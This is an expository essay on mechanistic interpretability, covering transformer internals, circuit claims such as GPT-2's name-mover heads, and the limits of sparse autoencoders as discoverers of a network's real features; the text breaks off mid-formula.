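# What claims about circuits and features in neural networks commit researchers to

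## Features, circuits and the parts of an explanatory claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs are good. Engineers can therefore inspect every number in the network and every step of its arithmetic and still not know why it answers as it does. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to a division of labour in which people specify how a model learns and training determines what it learns.

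Researchers who study the internals of neural networks make a few recurring kinds of claim. They say that a network contains a feature, that the feature represents something, that a component causes a behaviour, that several components form a circuit, or that the circuit implements an algorithm. Several of these claims often appear in one paper, but each commits researchers to more than the one before and needs its own evidence.

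### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most of this research now concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model calculates how probable each possible next token in a text is, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each one. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then has its own running vector, and researchers call these vectors the residual stream. Activations are the numbers that a network computes at some internal point for a given input.

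Each layer of the network changes the stream by addition. Write x for the stream as it enters a layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

x′ = x + Attn(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′),

where Attn is an attention module and MLP a multi-layer perceptron. Because every part only adds to the stream, its value at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the sum of all that earlier parts have added. Researchers lean heavily on this fact, since it lets them ask how much a single part contributed.

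The attention module carries information between positions through several parallel attention heads. A head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value at each position. It scores the query at one position against the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one, by the formula A = softmax(QᵀK / √d), where d is the length of a query vector. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head then averages the values by these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the stream.

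The MLP processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which means it multiplies the vector x by a matrix and adds a bias, applies a nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds another bias. The outputs of σ are the activations of the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Much early circuit work studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 heads in each layer.

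### Directions, probes and interventions

A vector of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of the d numbers, and researchers measure how much of it an activation contains by projecting the activation onto it. A single neuron is the special case where all the weight is on one number. There is some reason to study single neurons inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Nothing in the residual stream singles out individual numbers in this way, so a meaningful direction there may point anywhere.

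A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, and Barez and colleagues count probing without a further intervention as correlational evidence.

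Ablation means removing a component's contribution and observing what changes. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results that way when they studied GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output, so they replaced the output with its average over a reference set of sentences. This erases whatever varies across the set, such as which name a head outputs, and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name at all. The researcher's choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes.

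In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the second and observes the output. If the second run's output shifts towards the first's, the activation helped cause the difference between them. Wang and colleagues developed a finer version, path patching, which passes the swapped activation along chosen connections only. This let them separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads.

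A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. The method is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. SAEs trained on large models have produced millions of latents. Researchers who claim that a given latent is also a feature of the original network have to argue for that separately.

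### The three claims of *Zoom In*

The vocabulary of features and circuits goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second is that features connected by weights form circuits, which are subgraphs of the network's computation. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

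The essay calls the claims "deliberately speculative" and compares them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also meant their claims both as statements about what networks are like and as advice on how to study them. The advice can be good even if the statements are false, because looking for features may be useful even in a network where they are not the fundamental unit.

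Olah and colleagues' best-developed case is a family of neurons that they call curve detectors, and they offer seven arguments that these neurons do detect curves. Images synthesised to excite the neurons show curves, as do the photographs that excite them most. The neurons also respond as expected to artificial curves with many orientations and backgrounds, and when an image is rotated, one neuron in the family stops firing as the next starts. The other three arguments concern the wiring. The weights leading into the neurons look like a procedure for detecting curves, later neurons that detect circles and spirals draw on them, and a version with every weight set by hand responds in much the same way. Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause the neurons to fire and that any other cause is rare or weak, but they admit that they cannot rule out an occasional second use.

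The main difficulty, also found in the same network, is that some neurons respond to several different things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property common to all three. They call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections, which a researcher cannot consider one at a time. Much of the later work on directions and sparse autoencoders is an attempt to avoid this problem.

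### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

Philosophers of science had by then spent two decades studying what it takes to explain something by its mechanism, mostly in biology and neuroscience. Rabiza summarises the relevant accounts in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as entities and their activities, running from set-up conditions to termination conditions. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen wrote in 2005 that explaining a mechanism means finding its parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. Craver's 2007 diagram shows a system doing something and, beneath it, the parts and their activities. One can then look for a smaller mechanism inside each part, stopping at parts that a discipline treats as unproblematic.

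All of these accounts start from a phenomenon to be explained. For a network, a researcher specifies the phenomenon by choosing a set of inputs and a measure of the output.

Organisation is the easiest element to overlook. William Wimsatt distinguished mechanisms from aggregates. A clock works only if its parts stand in the right relations, while the mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged. The distinction matters for transformers because all the heads add to one residual stream, so a list of their contributions to an output can look like an aggregate. Organisation is present where the output of one head changes what a later head attends to or passes on.

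Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply this tradition to trained networks. Their premise is that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied as a biologist studies organisms. Programmers know the architecture they specified, but not the organisation that training produced. To find that organisation, researchers should break the behaviour into sub-functions (decomposition), assign these to parts of the network (localisation) and, where possible, rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

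Kästner and Crook use the curve detectors as their worked example. The full circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Olah's team sorted the neurons into families by what excites them, then followed the weights upstream from family to family. They used artificial stimuli to rule out a rival hypothesis, that the neurons recognise a limited set of curved objects. Kästner and Crook give most weight to the hand-built copy of the circuit, which they regard as a severe test because the hypothesis would probably have failed it if it were false. That seems right, since the copy has the structure that the hypothesis ascribes to the original, which makes its success stronger evidence than similar behaviour alone would be. However, different weights can still produce similar responses.

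Rabiza makes the mapping more explicit. In an image classifier, the entities are neurons, filters, layers and circuits, and the activities include convolution and pooling. The run begins with fixed parameters and an image and ends with a set of class probabilities. He also lists back-propagation and error minimisation among the activities, but these belong to training. They help explain how a network came to have its organisation, whereas a claim about a circuit concerns how the finished network works.

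Rabiza concedes in a footnote to his chapter that it may not be clear how network structures qualify as entities. He assumes for his purposes that a neuron is a mathematical abstraction of something in the hardware. This assumption is easier to accept for a neuron than for a direction, which may be a weighted combination of many neurons that the program never computes as a separate step.

### Words that change meaning between papers

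Researchers use the central terms differently. Olah and colleagues identify a feature with a direction. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, first define features as any interpretable properties encoded in neurons, which makes a feature something like "being curved", and then add that formally they are directions. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By this definition, a researcher who has only trained a successful probe has not yet found a feature. It is safest to distinguish the internal sense, in which a feature is a direction or another part of the activations, from the content sense, in which it is the property that this part supposedly represents.

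The meaning of "circuit" also varies. In *Zoom In*, the nodes of a circuit are features. Wang and colleagues use whole components such as attention heads, which they note is the coarser choice. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka require a circuit to be minimal, while Barez and colleagues require only that its parts jointly contribute to the behaviour, and treat the circuit as a description of a mechanism. In causal modelling, a mechanism is a function that turns the values of some variables into the values of others, which can be much less than the organised whole that philosophers mean by the term.

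The adjective "mechanistic" has the most complicated history, which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace in *Mechanistic?*. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier and were then facing growing criticism. In 2021 his group moved on to language models, whose behaviour researchers in natural language processing had been relating to neurons, attention patterns and layers since about 2016. The newcomers, many of whom joined out of concern about the risks of advanced AI, published mostly on blogs and forums and often did not know this earlier work.

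Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic". The narrow technical use covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, and the broader technical use covers any inspection of a model's internals. The two cultural uses refer to people, either the community that grew up around Olah's work or everyone who does interpretability research on AI. One consequence, they report, is that a popular guide to the field counted activation patching as mechanistic but left out the paper it credited with the technique.

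Some authors have proposed stricter definitions of the term. Barez and colleagues require work to engage with a model's internals and to make causal claims backed by intervention. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks for explanations that are causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, and that describe what is really in the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe say few have adopted an even stricter definition, which requires the complete causal path from input to output. Most early work in the field would not meet it. A paper's use of the term is therefore poor evidence of what the paper has established.

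### One claim taken apart

Wang and colleagues studied what they call indirect object identification. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours "Mary". They traced the last step to a group of attention heads they named Name Mover Heads, which "output the remaining name" and "copy the names they attend to". They write that a reserve group, which takes over when these heads are missing, moves the indirect object to the output. In short, they claim that certain attention heads in GPT-2 small move the right name to the output.

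Researchers who make an explanatory claim about a feature or circuit commit themselves to seven things: a unit, a content, a causal effect, a role, a place in an organisation, a level of description and a scope. These commitments partly depend on one another. For example, researchers have to decide what counts as a part before they can measure what it contributes.

The *unit* here is the attention head, and the claim concerns three heads, which Wang and colleagues label by layer and number as 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The architecture already divides the network into heads, which is an advantage, but this does not mean that each head does only one job. The same study found heads of a type known from other work being used in an unexpected way. The architecture does not pick out directions, so a researcher who uses a direction as the unit has to show in some other way that it belongs to the network.

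The *content* is what the head's output stands for. Wang and colleagues projected each head's output onto the unembedding vectors for the two names and found that the more a head attends to a name, the more its output favours that name, with a correlation above 0.81. This ties the output to the token "Mary". "The right name" is a richer description, and it could mean either the indirect object, the grammatical role the task is named after, or the name that occurs only once. The procedure that Wang and colleagues propose uses no grammar. It collects the names, drops any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. In their sentences the indirect object is always the name that occurs once, so the heads could be delivering a name under either description.

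To measure the *causal effect*, they used path patching. They replaced each head's activation with its activation on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, let the change affect the output only through the direct path, and measured how far the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John". This difference dropped sharply when they patched any of the three heads, but patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, caused a large rise.

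These two heads show why a strong effect on the output does not establish a head's *role*. They also attend to names and strongly affect the output, but they write in the opposite direction, making the name they attend to less likely. To test for copying, Wang and colleagues took the stream at the position of a name, passed it through a head's own matrices as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was in over 95% of cases for the three Name Mover Heads, against less than 20% for an average head. The evidence supports "copy" rather better than "move", since the information remains at the earlier position.

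A head that copies whatever it attends to would copy "John" as readily as "Mary". The Name Mover Heads favour "Mary" because of their place in an *organisation*. Other heads detect the repeated name, and a further group changes the Name Mover Heads' queries so that they give "John" less weight. The claim about these three heads therefore depends on a claim about the whole circuit of 26 heads.

The short sentence combines two *levels of description*. "A head attends and copies" describes matrices and weights, while "output the remaining name" is a step in an algorithm that a person could carry out on paper. Evidence that a head attends and copies is not automatically evidence that the network implements that step.

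The *scope* is narrower than the wording suggests. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates with single-token names and averaged over them. On these sentences, GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gives the right name a mean probability of 49%. In their circuit experiments, they intervened on attention heads but not on MLPs, although the model fails at the task when all MLPs after the first layer are removed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model, restates the finding as heads "responsible for getting the right answer" and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two figures need not conflict, since it is easier for the right name to outscore the wrong name than to rank first among all tokens. But changing the measure or the prompts changes the phenomenon, and the evidence from Wang and colleagues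 covers only the measures and prompts they used.

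## The claim that a feature is a real unit of the network

Wang and colleagues could appeal to the architecture when they treated attention heads as units. A researcher who calls a direction a feature cannot, and so has to explain why that direction, rather than a slightly different one, is a real unit of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and to check it against larger and smaller units. The meaning of that hypothesis depends on how the researcher defines a feature.

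### Competing definitions of the unit

The simplest definition equates features with neurons. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as one number in a layer's output, and a "concept" as a property that a person can describe in words. This commits the researchers to very little, since the network does compute each of these numbers separately. But a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts counts as one feature, and the definition offers no way to separate the two.

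Researchers who define a feature as a direction, as Olah and colleagues did, commit themselves to the claim that the property it represents lies along a single line in activation space, and that more of the property moves the activation further along that line. They also need evidence that the network uses the direction as a single unit.

A feature may also be a subspace, such as a plane. Someone who claims that a network stores the day of the week in a certain plane does not have to say which two axes of the plane are correct. This makes the claim weaker. It is also less useful, because one plane can hold many properties.

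Many papers call each latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) a feature. A latent has an encoder, which determines the inputs it fires on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that researchers interpret latents from the examples that activate them, and that a direction alone does not determine that set of examples. The set also depends on the bias and, in some SAEs, on competition from other latents. Researchers who call a latent a feature of the network are therefore making a claim about something that also depends on a second network, the SAE, including its size, training data and starting weights.

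In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition doesn't refer to any existing unit in the network being studied, so it allows for features that a small network stores only in overlapping form. However, it turns a claim about one network into a prediction about another that perhaps nobody has trained, and it assumes that different large networks would dedicate neurons to the same properties.

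### Linear representation and superposition

Most work on directions and latents relies on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions and that an activation is a weighted sum of them. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, write such a sum as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_p d_p,

where x̂ approximates the activation x, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and zᵢ is the amount of feature i on the given input. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two assertions in the hypothesis: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that the model's state is a sparse sum of such representations. Sparse means that only a few of the zᵢ differ from zero on any one input.

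The superposition hypothesis adds that p, the number of features, exceeds m, the number of dimensions. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so some of the features must overlap. If a later part of the network reads feature i by projecting the activation onto dᵢ, it obtains

dᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (dᵢ·dⱼ) zⱼ.

The first term is the feature and the rest is interference. Suppose the overlap with every other feature is 0.02. If ten others are active at strength 1, the interference is at most 0.2, which is small enough that we can still tell whether the feature is on or off. If 500 are active, it could reach 10, so superposition requires sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

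*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which a layer stores features along directions, from linear accessibility, in which the next layer can recover them by a linear operation. The vector used to read a feature can differ from the one used to write it. The paper proves that, under reasonable sparsity, one layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons and keep them linearly accessible. The proof does not show whether trained networks use this capacity. Costa and Tolooshams measure effective interference between two features as (dᵢ·dⱼ) times the average of zᵢzⱼ, so features that never occur together do not interfere, however close their directions are.

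If both hypotheses are true, there is a list of directions for researchers to find. But many lists can reproduce the same activations, so researchers need a further criterion to choose among them.

### How the training objective shapes the latents

In a sparse autoencoder the further criterion is sparsity. The network computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where the columns of W_dec are the decoder directions. In the standard version σ sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimises

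L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activation of the latents. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Researchers usually keep the decoder directions at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using smaller coefficients and longer directions. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each input. In both versions the loss depends only on the activations, not on how later layers use them.

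For example, let a and b be orthogonal directions of length 1, with b present only when a is. The dictionary {a, b} reconstructs the input a + b with two coefficients of 1, so its penalty, leaving out λ, is 2. The dictionary {a, (a+b)/√2} reconstructs it with one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. On inputs that contain a alone, both dictionaries have a penalty of 1. Both reconstruct these inputs perfectly, so the second has the lower loss and training favours it. Its second latent has absorbed a, and its first latent fires only when a is present without b.

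The result depends on b never occurring without a. Otherwise, the second dictionary would sometimes have to represent b alone by subtracting a, which is impossible because the coefficients cannot be negative. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption still helps it by freeing one of the k places for another latent.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this case using known features. They generated inputs from four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space, the first present 25% of the time and the others 5%, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first latent stopped firing on inputs containing both, and the second latent's decoder direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two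 latents were unaffected. By the arithmetic above, absorption lowers the average penalty for the pair only from 0.30 to about 0.27, but that was enough for the SAE to learn it.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in language models, using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. In one SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, a latent appears to fire on words that start with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fires instead. The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a small component along the direction that a probe had found for "starts with S". When they ablated the "short" latent, the model's tendency to name the correct letter fell far more than when they ablated any other latent. The ablation had no significant effect when they first removed the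 component along the probe's direction.

This second ablation suggests that the model carries the first letter of "short" along the same direction as the first letter of other S-words, and that the SAE has divided this direction between two latents. Without this evidence, the dictionary could be correct in representing "short" as a single unit, since nobody knows Gemma's true features. None of the SAEs for this model identified first letters as well as the probes did.

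Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. Their measure is conservative, since it counts a case only if all the main latents for a letter are inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates. It also depends on thresholds they chose by inspecting the data. Absorption was more frequent in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, so making an SAE larger does not solve the problem.

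Feature splitting, which was observed earlier, is less troublesome than absorption. A small SAE may have one latent for mathematical text where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry, and Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". A researcher can recover the broader category by checking whether either latent fires. With absorption, the latent has exceptions that a researcher would have no reason to suspect from its most strongly activating examples.

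### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs find the network's real units, dictionaries of different sizes should at least be compatible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents are canonical, which they define as forming a unique and complete set of atomic units, meaning units that don't divide into smaller ones.

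Researchers tested whether SAEs are complete with a method called stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which meant they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse, because the smaller SAE already had that information and now counted it twice. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE, with 768, had nothing close to it. The smaller SAEs were therefore missing information, not just representing the same information more coarsely.

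Leask and colleagues tested atomicity by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

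The example above helps explain these compounds. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that stores three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Being blue doesn't imply being square, or the reverse, but the penalty still favours a "blue square" latent as long as the dictionary has room for all nine.

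The evidence against atomicity is less conclusive than the evidence against completeness. The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. It also has a sparsity objective, so we have no more reason to call its parts atomic than to call the latents it divides atomic. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, but think larger SAEs are unlikely to find them.

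### The same data with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random seed that set the initial weights. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder gave the same match and both similarities were at least 0.7.

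Only 42% of the latents were shared. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, the shared proportion was 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

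Many of the unshared latents are easy to interpret, which suggests they are not simply failures. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting its activations, yet its nearest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between the SAEs to the loss function, which has many local minima, and conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space and not a list of the features the model truly uses.

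### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an interpretable latent is evidence of something the network learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. The copies served as a null model, a comparison system that lacks the claimed structure. For each of 100 latents from each SAE, a version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description and then used it to judge which marked tokens activated the latent.

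In many settings the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. But the scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, so that a word had no consistent vector. The random networks had therefore kept some of the structure of the text. If the inputs are already sparse sums, x = Dz, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sparse sum of different directions with the same coefficients. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure in this way or create new sparse structure, and they leave open which effect predominates.

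Latents from random networks, however, tended to fire on one token or a few at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues do not deny that SAEs find learned features in trained networks, but their result means that a good description of a latent, or a high average score for a dictionary, is weak evidence that the latents are learned features.

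### Features with more than one dimension

Some of this instability may come from looking for one-dimensional features where the network uses two-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues dispute the linear representation hypothesis's claim that features are one-dimensional, and they searched systematically for features that need several dimensions. Their best-known examples are days of the week and months of the year. In GPT-2, they found a cluster of SAE latents whose combined reconstructions of the weekday names lie on a circle.

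A circle needs two coordinates. If the seven days were evenly spaced around it, day n could sit at (cos 2πn/7, sin 2πn/7). The cosine alone is ambiguous, since with Monday at n = 0 it is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. One could also rotate both axes by any angle without losing information, so the plane is a good candidate for a unit of the network, but no particular pair of directions in it is. The paper's first version was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The later title is more exact, because a plane is still a linear subspace and the network may add its contents to the rest of the activation.

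An SAE has to cover such a plane with single directions, and different seeds may choose different ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. Just over half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. The average rate was about 75%. This does not contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose report, because they used a different model and a larger dictionary and also required the encoders to match.

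The unstable latents fired less often, and their descriptions more often concerned surface details such as fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of removing stable latents with that of removing four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Removing the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. A researcher who works with only the most reproducible latents therefore keeps most of what the dictionary captures.

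As a group, however, the unstable latents were more regular than they were individually. Their directions were concentrated in a lower-dimensional subspace than those of the stable latents, and the subspace from one run fit the unstable latents of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, made from 80 unrestricted directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself.

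The artificial case shows that a shared plane is enough to make latents unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is less certain for GPT-2. The effective dimension of the unstable set was still about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable set. Two subspaces that large will overlap a good deal whatever they contain, so finding that one recurs is much less specific than finding a circle of weekdays.

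The unit could also be a group of latents. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of activations and ask when a standard SAE could pick it out exactly. One latent divides the space with a flat boundary, so it can do this only if the smallest convex region around the concept's activations does not touch the smallest one around all the others. Several latents that must all fire together can pick out more concepts, because each can exclude different activations, but they still fail if any other activation lies inside the concept's convex region. The theorems establish when suitable latents could exist, but not whether training will find them.

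### Better dictionaries and a narrower claim

Some researchers regard these results as faults of current training methods. Gerasimov and colleagues list several attempts to make dictionaries agree, including tying decoder directions to patterns in the data, combining SAEs from several seeds, training on text that the model itself generated, and ordering the latents so that the first few must reconstruct the activation as well as they can before the next ones add detail. Matryoshka SAEs also use this kind of ordering, and Costa and Tolooshams cite them as a response to absorption. In the worked example, a dictionary with room only for the latent for a must also use it on a + b, which makes that latent less likely to be inactive there.

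The choice of SAE already makes a considerable difference, as the measurements by Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 show:

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

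The L1 dictionary is the most reproducible, but it uses almost three times as many active latents as the smaller TopK dictionary and its reconstruction is slightly worse. JumpReLU matches the reconstruction of the larger TopK dictionary with about a third as many unstable latents. Longer training reduces the unstable share, but in the main TopK setting it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance, but building it required training several SAEs first.

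Reproducibility distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though the latents could still receive high interpretability scores. But a latent that recurs across seeds may still not be a unit of the network. In the worked example, the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss, so every run could learn the same latent for a, which fails whenever b is present. Comparing seeds can filter out accidents of a particular run, but it can't detect a bias that the objective introduces into every run.

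Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on different grounds. They accept that SAEs do poorly when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. They describe a comparison covering 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. They find this unsurprising, since a reconstruction contains less information than the original. In another comparison, with 500 concepts, simple methods such as prompting beat SAEs both at detecting a concept in a text and at making a model write about it.

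Some researchers claim that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are valuable when the researcher does not know the concept in advance. Someone who wants to know what makes readers click on a headline can train an SAE on headlines, see which latents predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. This produces a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, which the researcher can test on new headlines without the SAE. For this purpose the dictionary need not be unique or atomic, and a concept that appears with only one random seed may still be worth testing.

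This is a good defence of SAEs as a source of hypotheses, and it does not require any latent to be a real unit of the network. It gives less support to negative findings. If an SAE has no latent for deception, or has one that does not activate on a particular answer, another latent may have absorbed the concept, or the concept may appear in a dictionary trained with a different seed.

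## The claim that a feature represents something

A researcher who has shown that a direction is a stable unit of a network still has to show what it stands for. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing that does the representing, from its content, what it stands for. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a neuron, a direction or a plane, and the content might be curves, positive sentiment or the day of the week.

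In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams applies this distinction to the internal and content senses of "feature" and shows how easily authors slip from one to the other. Olah and colleagues write that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles. They also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are contents. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but sometimes for directions in activation space.

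The two senses raise separate questions. Whether an image classifier represents dogs or merely fluffy things is a question about content, while whether it does so with single neurons or with directions, and in which layer, is a question about vehicles. The experiments with different random seeds were about vehicles.

"Representation" is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that machine-learning researchers often use it for any intermediate activation. Every network contains representations in that sense, so researchers need no evidence to say that a network has them. In the stricter, philosophical sense, a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and thereby drive suitable behaviour.

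### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the stricter sense into a set of tests. She divides a network at some layer. The earlier part turns an input s into an activation h(s), and the later part turns h(s) into an output. On her account, the activations represent a property Z, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, if they carry information about Z, the network uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent Z. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

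Information is the easiest condition to test. The mutual information between the property and the activations is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

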